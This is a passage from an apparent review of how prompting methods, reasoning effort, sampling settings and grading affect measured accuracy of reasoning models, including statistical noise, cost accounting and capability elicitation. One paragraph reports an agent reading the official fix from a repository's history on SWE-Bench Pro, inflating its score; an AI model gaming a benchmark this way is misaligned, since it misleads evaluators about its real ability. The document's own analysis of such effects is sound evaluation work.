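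This resembles the forced baseline, but the models could write up to 8,192 tokens, and only the first boxed answer counted. Some models reasoned after answering. Qwen3-235B answered "yes" to a question about a crab and a king-size mattress, then compared their sizes and changed its answer to "no", but it was scored on the "yes".

Formatting failures caused part of the loss. DeepSeek left its first box empty, unclosed or unreadable in 33% of its outputs, and all of these counted as wrong. Such failures could explain much of the drop on yes-or-no questions, but on open-ended problems they affected under 6% of all outputs, far too few to explain a 51-point drop.

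### Reasoning that is never written

A model still does some computation when it answers without written reasoning. Qwen4-Max solved 83.9% of its MATH-500 sample when forced to answer in at most 16 tokens, while the median model in the panel solved 22.3% of the full set. Qwen4-Max must have done more of the computation within the network or memorised more of the answers, which is possible because the problems are public.

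Wang and colleagues at OpenAI, in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), found that models' ability to reason without writing out the steps closely tracks improvements in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. Accuracy on forced direct answers may therefore keep rising as models improve. Because those answers can still involve unwritten reasoning, comparing against them measures only what written reasoning adds.

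### Flagship models that always reason

Evaluators can no longer get a direct answer from many of the strongest models by switching reasoning off. *Thinking*, in Anthropic's developer documentation, lists the settings each model accepts. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 reject any request to disable thinking. Claude Sonnet 5 still allows it, as do Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 except at their two highest effort levels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejects the ordinary off setting but has another that stops it from thinking before it answers.

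OpenAI's effort setting "none" switches reasoning off. OpenAI lists GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol as not accepting it, while the older GPT-5.5 does. According to Microsoft's developer reference page *ReasoningEffort type*, OpenAI's reasoning models before GPT-5.1 did not support "none", but GPT-5.1 used it by default.

Google does not let users turn thinking off for Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tinfoil, a service that hosts models, lists two models from outside the three largest American developers, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM-5.3, as always reasoning.

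A forced baseline may not be possible either, because it requires the evaluator to write the start of the model's reply. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models reject requests that include a partly written reply. Asking Fable 5.2 for a direct answer is no substitute, because that does not reliably stop it from thinking.

For these models, *w* should also include hidden reasoning tokens. A model may generate thousands of them before a visible answer of three tokens, which would look direct if judged by its visible length alone. OpenAI reports the number of reasoning tokens with each response, so an evaluator can include them in the answer's length. A study could then report how many of its "direct" answers involved hidden reasoning, and how much.

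A model such as Fable 5.2 may still answer some requests without thinking, because it can skip thinking when a question seems simple. Comparing those answers with the rest would mostly compare easy questions with hard ones. It is fairer to give the model the same questions at its lowest effort level and at higher ones. This measures the effect of more reasoning, although it can't show how the model would answer with none.

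The chain-of-thought condition can cause problems too. Anthropic warns that Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and several other models might refuse a request to reproduce their internal reasoning in the visible answer. An ordinary request to show the steps of a calculation may not trigger a refusal, but evaluators should still count refusals separately from wrong answers. Otherwise, the prompt could appear to make the model worse at the task.

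## Test settings that create or hide a prompting effect

A study with a carefully chosen baseline can still produce a misleading result, because scores also depend on how the researchers run the model. One result appears to contradict most of the evidence that reasoning models gain little from older prompting methods. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven small models on six sets of mathematics problems and found that chain-of-thought prompting raised accuracy in 72% of cases. Five of the models came from DeepSeek-AI, which had trained them on DeepSeek-R1's output.

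The table shows how those five did on AIME 2024. The last column gives DeepSeek-AI's own scores, from *DeepSeek-R1*, for prompts without examples.

| Model | Plain question | "Let's think step by step" | Five examples | One example | DeepSeek-AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 3.3% | 3.3% | 6.7% | 13.3% | 28.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.7% | 6.7% | 20.0% | 23.3% | 55.5% |
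| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 36.7% | 3.3% | 23.3% | – | 50.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 6.7% | 13.3% | 33.0% | 36.7% | 69.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 10.0% | 13.3% | 43.3% | 56.7% | 72.6% |

The 32-billion-parameter model solved 3 of the 30 problems with the plain question, 17 with one example and 13 with five. Even if the 13 included none of the original 3, chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 13 gained and 3 lost only about 2% of the time. The examples therefore had some effect, but the model's best score was still 16 percentage points below what DeepSeek-AI measured without examples.

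An independent test supports DeepSeek-AI's scores. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured 28.7% for the 1.5B model and 52.3% for the 7B model on the same exam. The low baselines must therefore come from how Ge and colleagues ran the models.

DeepSeek-AI reported 72.6% with a prompt that asked the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. When Ge and colleagues added a similar instruction, "Let's think step by step", the 32B model scored 13.3%, 59 points lower. A missing instruction to reason therefore can't explain their low scores.

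### What could have lowered the baseline

| Setting | Ge and colleagues | DeepSeek-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Text around the question | "Question:" before it, "Answer:" after it | A request to reason step by step and box the answer |
| Temperature | 0 | 0.6 |
| Answers per AIME question | 1 | 64 |
| Token limit | 2,048 on three easy sets, 32,768 on AIME | 32,768 |

The first setting to check is the chat template, the fixed text that a program puts around a user's message. It includes special markers for the user's turn, the model's turn and, for reasoning models, the thinking section. Reasoning models are trained to start their long chain of thought after those markers. If the prompt has only "Question:" and "Answer:", a model may treat it as ordinary text to continue and write a short answer straight away. Ge and colleagues found many responses with fewer than 30 thinking tokens when they gave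 reasoning models plain questions from MATH.

Greedy decoding can cause the opposite problem, the endless repetition that the Qwen team warns about. Once a model has repeated a passage, another repetition can become the most probable continuation, and at temperature 0 there is no random sampling to break the loop. DeepSeek-AI reports in *DeepSeek-R1* that greedy decoding made long-reasoning models repeat themselves more and scores vary more between versions of a model. Salah and Muneer (2026) report in *Temperature-Dependent Performance of Prompting Strategies in Extended Reasoning Large Language Models* that DeepSeek's documentation recommends a temperature of 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid such loops.

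The plain condition shows signs of such loops. Ge and colleagues counted "reflections", phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", and found an average of 414 per AIME problem for the 32B model, which they interpret as overthinking. The full DeepSeek-R1 averaged about 8,800 thinking tokens on a set of 2024 competition problems. At that length, 414 reflections would mean one every 21 tokens, which looks more like the model repeating a phrase than checking its work.

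We can't tell from the average how many responses looped. A response that writes "wait" every ten tokens until it reaches the limit contains the word about 3,300 times, so four such responses among 30 alone would raise the average above 400. The other failures could have different causes.

The token limit is an unlikely cause on AIME, where both teams allowed 32,768 tokens. On GSM8K and the other two easy sets, the 2,048-token limit would have cut off any chain that looped or ran long. The program may also have misread some answers, as happened with Qwen in the tests by Pushkin and colleagues, because the plain prompt specified no answer format while the examples ended with "The answer is".

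### The model with different labels

The Llama-based 8B model had a much higher baseline than the other four models. Ge and colleagues replaced "Question:" and "Answer:" in its prompts with "User:" and "Assistant:", which are closer to the labels in DeepSeek's own template. It scored 36.7% on the plain question and averaged 60 reflections per problem, while the four Qwen-based models averaged between 414 and 838. Its score fell with both kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, to 23.3% with five examples and 3.3% with the step-by-step sentence.

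Greedy decoding and the token limit were the same for all five models, so neither alone can explain the low baselines. The labels are a plausible explanation, but this model also started from a different base model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels.

The examples may have helped the Qwen-based models by changing how they answered. Each example showed a short worked solution after "Answer:", and the models seem to have copied that style. With five examples, the 32B model's reflections fell from 414 to 2.6 per AIME problem, and on MATH many of the correct solutions had only about 100 thinking tokens. If the models did copy the examples, the experiment found that the short written steps of 2022 did better than reasoning that wasn't working properly.

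Ge and colleagues instead propose that reasoning training makes models overfit to words such as "wait", and that prompts correct this. Their evidence is that the Llama-based model attends more to such words than the model it was trained from does. But the Llama-based model's AIME score fell with both prompts.

The claim that the settings broke the baseline is still an inference. A rerun could test it by giving the same models the same three prompts, with the bare labels and with the proper template, at temperatures of 0 and 0.6. If the proper template alone raised the plain-question score to around 70%, the bare labels were the main cause of the low baseline. If five examples still added 30 points to that score, the original conclusion would be right.

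### Templates in other studies

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested several models with three formats: a mathematics prompt inside the model's chat template, the question alone inside the template, and the question with no template. Models generally did best with the mathematics prompt inside the template, and removing the template lowered accuracy, particularly for models trained to follow instructions. Base models, which lack that training, can be an exception. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that one base model, Qwen2.5-Math, may do better without a template.

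Their mathematics prompt ends with "Think step by step before answering", so the experiment can't separate the effect of that instruction from the effect of specifying the answer format. DeepSeek-AI's prompts for several standard tests contain the same kind of instruction. Published scores for reasoning models are therefore often obtained with chain-of-thought prompts. A researcher who adds "think step by step" and compares the result with a published score may be comparing two chain-of-thought prompts.

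### When a token limit favours short answers

A token limit affects prompts differently if they change how much a model writes. If an unfinished response counts as wrong, then

measured accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of the finished responses

Suppose 95% of the responses a model finishes are correct with either prompt. It finishes 60% of its responses within the output limit when given a plain question, and 90% when given worked examples, because the examples lead it to write less. It therefore scores 57% with the plain question and 85.5% with the examples. The 28.5-point gain comes entirely from finishing more responses, and it would disappear if the limit were high enough for every response to finish.

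The same limit can also hide a benefit. Asking a model to check its work will usually lengthen the response, so a tight limit could cut off enough responses to cancel the gain from any errors the check corrects. Reporting how many responses hit the limit under each prompt would reveal both problems.

Raising the token limit doesn't make every long response correct. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that responses close to 32,768 tokens were almost always wrong, but longer responses were also more likely to be wrong well below the limit. Length-weighted voting relies on this link between length and error.

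### Temperature and the prompt together

Temperature can change a score as much as many prompting methods do. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested nine models at eleven temperatures from 0 to 1 and found that the same model's score varied by up to 15 points. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most probable tokens, moved scores by up to 8 points. Higher temperatures generally produced better peak accuracy but also more variation between runs.

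Salah and Muneer tested whether the best temperature depends on the prompt. They gave xAI's Grok-4.1 39 olympiad-level problems from AMO-Bench, a set of original problems written to be hard for leading models. They combined two prompts, one with "Solve this step by step" and one without, with four temperatures, and ran everything with reasoning on and off. That made 16 configurations and 624 responses, one for each problem in each configuration. These are the results with reasoning on:

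| Temperature | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| 0.4 | 23 of 39 | 21 of 39 |
| 0.7 | 23 of 39 | 20 of 39 |
| 1.0 | 20 of 39 | 23 of 39 |

Salah and Muneer conclude that the plain prompt is better at moderate temperatures and the instruction is better at 1.0. But the two prompts never differ by more than three problems out of 39 at any temperature. Even if both prompts had the same results on the other 36, chance would give one of them a three-problem lead a quarter of the time. Across all four temperatures, the plain prompt solved 87 of 156 problems and the instruction solved 85. The two prompts tie at 23 when each is run at its best temperature.

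Their other main finding is that the benefit of reasoning grows from 6 times at temperature 0 to 14.3 times at 1.0. The number of problems the model solved with reasoning barely changed, from 42 of 78 to 43. The ratio grew because the number solved without reasoning fell from 7 to 3. Measured in percentage points, the benefit rose from 45 to 51.

Grading affected measured accuracy about as much as the prompt did. Salah and Muneer checked all 624 responses by hand, which raised overall accuracy from 22–24% to 29–32%. Most of the increase came from correcting cases where the grading program had cut off a formula or rejected an equivalent answer.

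### The noise in 30 questions

AIME 2024 has 30 questions, so each one is worth 3.3 points. If a model has accuracy *p* and answers *n* questions once each, the standard error of its score is

√(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

For *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 30, the standard error is √(0.25 ÷ 30) = 0.091, or 9.1 points. The usual 95% interval is about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%. If two prompts are tested on separate sets of 30 questions, their scores would have to differ by about 25 points for the difference to be statistically significant. For a 5-point difference to be significant, each prompt would need about 770 questions.

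This error has two sources: a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and a different set of 30 questions might be easier or harder for it. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the 7B DeepSeek model ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. Its scores averaged 52.3%, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points. At that accuracy, the formula gives a total error of 9.1 points. The squares of independent errors add, so the choice of questions accounts for √(9.1² − 6.3²), or about 6.6 points.

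Repeated runs reduce only the first source. Averaging ten runs cuts the 6.3 points to 2.0, and averaging 64, as DeepSeek-AI did, cuts it to 0.8. The other 6.6 points shrink only with more questions, so a developer who cares about mathematics problems in general, not just those 30, needs a larger test.

Comparing prompts on the same questions removes some of this error, since a hard question is usually hard under both prompts. The researcher runs each question several times with each prompt and calculates the difference between the two success rates. The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √*n*, where *n* is the number of questions. If the standard deviation is 20 points, 30 questions give a standard error of 3.7 points.

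These approximations are rough on small tests. Hochlehnert and colleagues cite a 2025 position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova that advises against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When each question has one answer per prompt, it is safer to use an exact test, which counts how many questions the model answered correctly with each prompt but not the other.

Noise also affects the one-example result. With one to five examples, the 32B model solved 17, 12, 9, 13 and 13 problems, respectively. Ge and colleagues conclude that one example is best. It was best or tied for best in all four Qwen-based models. That makes pure luck less likely, but all four answered the same 30 questions. A different example or a different year's exam could change the order.

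### Published gains on a retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues examined how much such choices matter by retesting models whose developers had reported gains from further training. For AIME 2024, the original evaluations used temperatures from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and between 1 and 64 answers per question. The retest used one software setup, each model's best sampling settings, a suitable template and ten runs. All the models below started from the 1.5B DeepSeek model, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across runs.

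| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10–15 points across several tests. In the retest, the models' largest gain on AIME 2024 was 2.6 points, with a standard error of 2.9. DeepScaleR's gain of 8.3 points was more than three standard errors and largely held up on the 2025 exam. These gains came from training, not prompting, but many reported prompting gains are no larger than those that disappeared in the retest.

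The retest changed several settings at once, so we can't tell which one inflated the original gains. Hardware may also matter. The same 7B model's average on AIME 2024 differed by up to 6 points across five computer clusters, because small rounding differences can change a token and everything after it. Some of that spread is probably noise, since five averages with an error of 2 points each would typically span 4 to 5 points anyway.

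Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small tests, a generous token limit, the model's own template, and a program that recognises equivalent answers. They also recommend tuning temperature and top-p for each model, then keeping them fixed across tasks. Salah and Muneer recommend tuning temperature and prompt together. That is reasonable if the tuning uses questions that are not in the test and gives each prompt the same number of attempts, since a prompt with more attempts is more likely to score high by chance.

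### What a study needs to report

A reader can interpret a prompting result only if the study reports these settings:

| Setting | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, reasoning mode and effort level |
| Prompts | Full text for every condition, including the chat template and any instruction in the baseline |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p and number of runs per question |
| Length | Token limit, and the share of responses that hit it under each prompt |
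| Grading | How the program finds the answer, and the share of outputs it can't read under each prompt |
| Uncertainty | Number of questions, spread across runs, and questions gained and lost between prompts |
| Equipment | Inference software and hardware |

Researchers need to report the shares of cut-off and unreadable responses separately for each prompt, because an overall figure can hide a failure that affects only the baseline. Publishing the raw outputs lets others check for loops and misread answers.

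Before comparing prompts, researchers should also try to reproduce the developer's published score with the developer's settings. For the 32B model, a first score of around 10% instead of the published 72.6% would have been a reason to check the template and temperature before testing examples.

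## What a larger thinking budget buys

A developer who wants better answers from a reasoning model can keep the same prompt and let the model think for longer. A prompting method that uses extra tokens therefore has to improve answers more than spending those tokens on ordinary thinking would.

### Effort levels, caps and budget forcing

Developers implement effort levels such as "low" and "high" in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained its gpt-oss models to follow effort keywords in the prompt, while Qwen3 enforces a budget by interrupting the reasoning. "High" may mean quite different things on different models. A token cap is simpler, since it only sets a maximum.

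Budget forcing edits the chain while the model is writing it. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested it on s1-32B, a Qwen2.5 model they trained on 1,000 problems with written reasoning. To shorten a chain, their program inserts the marker that ends the thinking section, so the model has to answer. To lengthen one, the program blocks that marker and adds the word "Wait". In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to stop. After "Wait", it counted again and found three.

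On AIME 2024, s1-32B scored 50.0% without intervention and at most 56.7% when forced to keep thinking, a gain of two questions out of 30. Forcing it to continue twice with "Wait" gave 53.3%, while "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no added word gave 50.0%, a difference of one question. Blocking the end-of-thinking marker too often sent the model into loops.

*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that s1's performance rose with the fourth "Wait" and fell with the fifth. Most of the published rise in accuracy came at the low end of the curve, where the program cut chains short. A graph that starts with unfinished chains will slope upwards even if the model gains nothing from thinking past its usual stopping point.

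### Switching reasoning on, then adding more

The IBM study by Preet and colleagues separates the effect of turning reasoning on from the effect of a larger budget. It capped reasoning at 1,024 tokens in the low setting and 8,192 in the medium one, with another 4,096 tokens for the answer. The logs for two models recorded no reasoning tokens in the "off" setting.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low | Medium |
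|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 61.20% | 73.37% | 73.94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.11% | 68.11% | 70.22% |

Raising the thinking budget from off to medium added 12.74 points for GPT-5.4 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4. The eightfold increase from low to medium added between 0.48 and 2.10 points across GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Preet and colleagues conclude that turning reasoning on matters far more than increasing the budget. This holds for GPT-5.4 but not for Claude Sonnet 4, which gained nothing at the low setting even though it used 406 reasoning tokens per question. All of its improvement came from the larger budget.

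At the medium setting, the models used an average of only 7% to 20% of that budget, or 590 to 1,611 reasoning tokens. Raising the cap can't help a model that doesn't reach it. A few questions may have reached the cap despite the low averages, though, and the models used 342 to 788 more tokens per question at medium than at low. The questions were all multiple-choice, and many may not need a long chain of reasoning.

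*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar early gain for GPT-5.4. The model's chance-corrected agreement score rose from 0.701 with no reasoning to 0.760 at low effort, then barely changed at higher effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed between 0.788 and 0.794 at every level.

### Tasks where accuracy keeps rising

Long tasks can reward much more thinking. *Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on 210 data tasks of the kind found in large companies.

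| Model | Low | Medium | High | Extra-high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 49.6 | 55.5 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 45.1 | 47.6 | 51.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 19.5 | 25.4 | 40.3 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.9 | 26.2 | – |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 21.1 | 26.3 | 24.4 | – |

The Claude and GPT models in the table improved at every step, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 32.3 points in all. The other two models scored slightly lower at high than at medium, but drops of one or two points on 210 tasks could be chance. Few prompts in the studies of reasoning models produced gains nearly as large as those from a larger thinking budget.

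Such curves are harder to interpret because an agent may also act differently at higher effort. Sun and colleagues found that in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the project history sometimes contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, its score at extra-high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%, which suggests that part of the apparent benefit of thinking came from looking up the answer.

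Thinking also can't replace information that the model fails to extract. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), a visual test with 85 questions, moving GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to extra-high effort raised accuracy from 2.4% to 10.6% but multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold. Spending 31 times as much on Claude Fable 5 brought no improvement. The models missed relevant details in the image, and further reasoning didn't supply them.

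### Steps the model did not need

Even when thinking helps, a model may write more of it than necessary. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, divided correct chains into steps, cut each chain after its first step, its second and so on, and made the model answer at each cut. They define redundancy as

redundancy = 1 − *k* ÷ *N*

where *N* is the number of steps in the chain and *k* is the earliest cut at which the model gives the right answer. If a 20-step chain already leads to the right answer after step 4, its redundancy is 80%.

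Across four reasoning models on GSM8K and MATH-500, average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93%. In six of the eight combinations of model and test, at least half of the correct chains needed only their first step. Redundancy was lower on harder problems, but still between 46% and 85% at the hardest level of MATH-500.

These figures probably overstate the waste. The earliest cut was after one step, so there was no comparison with an answer given without any thinking. A model that could solve the problem without thinking would therefore appear to need one step. Taking the first correct answer among many cuts also counts lucky guesses. A developer also can't stop a chain at step *k*, because finding *k* requires the answer key.

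Zhai and colleagues attribute the extra steps to the training reward. If training rewards only a correct final answer, another attempt at progress might help and carries no penalty. In their mathematical model, no strategy with a finite average number of steps is optimal, and subtracting a small penalty for each step would remove the incentive to continue. The model assumes that extra steps never undo earlier progress, but the self-revision experiments described earlier show that revising can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

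### Why long chains are wrong more often

Zhai and colleagues also sorted each model's MATH-500 chains by length. DeepSeek-R1 was right 93.3% of the time in its best groups, which contained fairly short chains, and 44.4% of the time in the longest tenth. Hard questions lead to longer chains, so these results don't show that length caused the errors.

Suppose a model answers easy questions with 1,000 tokens and gets 95% right, and answers hard ones with 8,000 tokens and gets 40% right. With only 1,000 tokens, it would get 20% of the hard ones right. Longer thinking doubles its accuracy on the hard questions, yet across all its answers, long chains fail far more often than short ones because the model uses them only on hard questions.

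Comparing several chains for the same question removes this problem. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, drew 50 chains from DeepSeek-R1 for each AIME 2024 problem and grouped them by length. On several problems, accuracy rose with length and then fell. In multiplication, the model always succeeded with numbers of up to six digits and almost always failed above twelve, whatever the length of its chain, and the same rise and fall appeared only for numbers between those sizes. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) likewise found that length made the most difference on questions that a model solves some of the time.

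Even on a single question, longer chains can be wrong more often, because a chain that happens to start with the right idea finishes early, while one that starts badly has to backtrack. Muennighoff and colleagues tested two ways of controlling length on the same model and exam. When they kept sampling until a chain fit under a length limit, which took an average of 655 attempts at the strictest limit, accuracy tended to fall as they raised the limit. When they imposed the length by budget forcing, accuracy rose with length until it levelled off.

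Selecting short chains picks out the attempts that went well, but cutting a long chain short does not make it one of them. A developer therefore cannot use the best length in DeepSeek-R1's results as a setting. Marjanović and colleagues warn against reading their results as evidence against test-time scaling.

### When more thinking causes errors

To show that thinking does harm, researchers have to vary the amount of thinking themselves. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) did this by asking for different budgets in the prompt or using built-in effort levels. They also compared answers to the same question that naturally differed in length.

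One of their tasks says that you have an apple and an orange, adds some irrelevant mathematics, and asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without extended reasoning, but only about 85–90% with the largest budgets. Because the researchers set the budget, the drop can't be explained by the model choosing to think longer on harder questions. In its chains of thought, the model considers the simple answer, then returns to the irrelevant details.

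When the researchers put five distractions in the prompt and let the model choose how long to reason, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. It showed no such fall when they varied the budget, so the long answers may have resulted from confusion rather than caused it. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable under the imposed budgets. None of the models lost accuracy with longer reasoning on GSM8K or the other standard arithmetic tests.

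In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. With more thinking, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to hours of study, the best predictor, and more to sleep and stress. Adding 8 or 16 examples of real students with their grades largely corrected this. The examples showed which habits mattered in this data, and the model could not have worked that out by thinking longer.

The problem still appeared in tests from 2026, though it depends on the model. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that with misleading text in the prompt, longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark and model tested. It compared answers at the lengths the models produced on their own, so the longer ones may again be cases where the reasoning had already gone wrong.

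*CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images, compared effort levels on 200 questions. OpenAI's Sol model rose from 59.5% at low effort to 74.0% at high, while Google's Gemini fell from 15.5% to 8.0%. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large, but the initial output limit was the same at both levels, so longer reasoning may have had less room to finish. The effect also varied by topic for Sol, which rose from 4 to 10 correct out of 10 on pendulum questions but fell from 7 to 5 on questions about stress patterns in a loaded material.

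A few lost tasks are weak evidence that more thinking hurts. When Sun and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol from high to extra-high effort on 89 command-line tasks, it solved five tasks it had failed at high effort and failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per level, and in a separate check with four runs, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance.

### Counting the whole cost

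A fair comparison has to count everything a method uses. In money, the cost of one answer is

total cost = Σ [input tokens × input price + (thinking tokens + visible tokens) × output price]

summed over every call, including discarded samples, failed attempts and calls to an evaluator. Hariri and colleagues recommend stating the unit of cost and reporting separately any resources that don't convert into it. They also note that evaluation can grow faster than sampling. A method that compares every pair among ten answers needs 45 comparisons. A better rule for choosing among finished answers may raise accuracy, but it can't save tokens that the model has already written.

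In long conversations with tools, input tokens also add substantially to the cost. Sun and colleagues found that SWE-Bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level cost $0.27 at low effort and $1.24 at extra-high. The number of model calls nearly doubled, and each call processed the growing history again. Switching reasoning off did not always save money. On one set of tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, and needed 21.5 calls instead of 5.4.

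*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) provides figures for a worked example. GPT-5.4 became much more accurate with more effort on the paper's longest problems about what is in front of or behind what. If a developer instead takes a majority vote over five low-effort answers, each question has two possible answers, and each attempt is independently right 64.5% of the time, the vote is right 75.7% of the time.

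| Method | Accuracy | Thinking tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, low effort | 64.5% | 3,623 |
| Vote of five, low effort (calculated) | 75.7% | 18,115 |
| One answer, medium effort | 85.0% | 10,230 |
| One answer, high effort | 94.0% | 15,130 |

Voting is 11 points more accurate than a single low-effort answer when the two are compared question by question. But it is the worse choice at equal cost, because one medium- or high-effort answer is more accurate and costs less. A study that held effort at "low" and reported only accuracy would recommend the wrong method.

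To compare methods, plot accuracy against total tokens, with one point for each method and setting. A method is worth considering if no other point uses fewer tokens and is at least as accurate. Tokens per correct answer is a less useful measure. Low effort needs about 5,600 and high effort about 16,100, so low effort looks best even though more than a third of its answers are wrong.

The plot can change with the task. When the test presented the same problems in an equivalent form, low effort used only 910 tokens and scored 53.0%, while high effort used 16,641 and scored 65.0%. In that case, five low-effort answers would use fewer tokens than one medium-effort answer, so voting could be a reasonable way to save tokens.

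Waiting time can also change the order. At 100 tokens per second, the high-effort answer in the table takes about 150 seconds, while five low-effort chains of average length run in parallel take about 36 seconds. Sun and colleagues value waiting at the average US wage of $33.54 an hour, so the longer wait costs $1.41. This assumes the user does nothing else while waiting, so the estimate fits a person at a screen better than an overnight job.

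### Paying for more only after a failure

A developer who can check answers can start each task at the lowest effort level and retry at the highest only if the first answer fails the check. When Sun and colleagues tested this rule on the command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 83.0% when it always used the highest level, and the rule cost 17.4% less. Across eight models, the median saving over always using the highest level was 25.3% on AIME and 41.5% on GPQA Diamond.

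The comparison favours the rule over the fixed setting because only the rule gets a second attempt and a reliable check. If a retry succeeds whenever the ordinary top-effort run would have, the rule cannot solve fewer tasks. On AIME and GPQA Diamond, the check also requires the answer key. The result is most useful for work such as programming, where good tests may already exist. Asking the models to choose their own effort level from the task description gave no consistent advantage over choosing at random.

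### Asking for shorter reasoning

A prompt can also ask for less thinking, but models follow such requests poorly. When Muennighoff and colleagues stated a token limit in the prompt, s1-32B kept to it in only two of five settings, and its best score was 40.0%, ten points below its score without a limit. When they limited the number of steps instead, the model wrote fewer but longer steps and used a similar number of tokens in total. A general request to think briefly or at length was better at changing how much the model thought. Marjanović and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 also struggled to keep to token budgets in its prompt.

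Enforcing a limit saves tokens more reliably. Without a limit, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,388 thinking tokens per GSM8K problem. Marjanović and colleagues stopped its thinking at various limits and made it answer from whatever it had written. Cutting the tokens nearly in half didn't substantially reduce accuracy. GSM8K is easy for this model, so the same cut could reduce accuracy much more on a hard competition problem.

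This method requires control over the model's raw output. With a commercial model that hides its thinking, lowering the effort level is safer than setting a hard cap, which can leave the user without an answer. A developer who also asks the model to be brief can test that request by comparing accuracy and billed thinking tokens with and without it.

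## Finding out what a model can do

A developer choosing a prompt or an effort level usually wants good answers at a reasonable cost. An evaluator testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network needs to know the most it can do, even if finding out is expensive. Evaluators use the same prompts, tools and repeated sampling to get the model's best performance, and they call this elicitation.

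### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score an evaluator measures and the score the same model would reach with better prompts, tools or sampling:

elicitation gap = best achievable score − measured score

Nobody knows a model's best achievable score, because someone may still find a better prompt or tool. If an evaluator finds one, the gap between the earlier score and the best achievable score was at least as large as the improvement, but a failed search doesn't show that the gap is zero.

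*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks in two forms. Offline, the model read the task and returned a complete plan. Online, it acted one step at a time through tools, and an impossible action ended the attempt. The online form can't be harder, because an agent has enough tool calls to read the task, work out the whole plan as it would offline, and then carry it out. Yet the best offline setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks, and no online setup solved more than 40%. The model with the best offline score therefore lost at least 38 percentage points because of how it worked online, not because the tasks were beyond it.

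Changing the prompt made less difference. Chain-of-thought and plan-then-solve prompts raised offline success by up to 20 points for three of the four models, but none of the gains was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Tree of thoughts used about ten times as many tokens as a direct prompt and showed no clear benefit. One of the models was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old, so these results are weak evidence about current flagship models.

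### Gains measured in training compute

Evaluators would like to know in advance how much elicitation could add. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, tried to put prompts, tools and sampling methods on one scale. They asked how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

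compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ ÷ *C*

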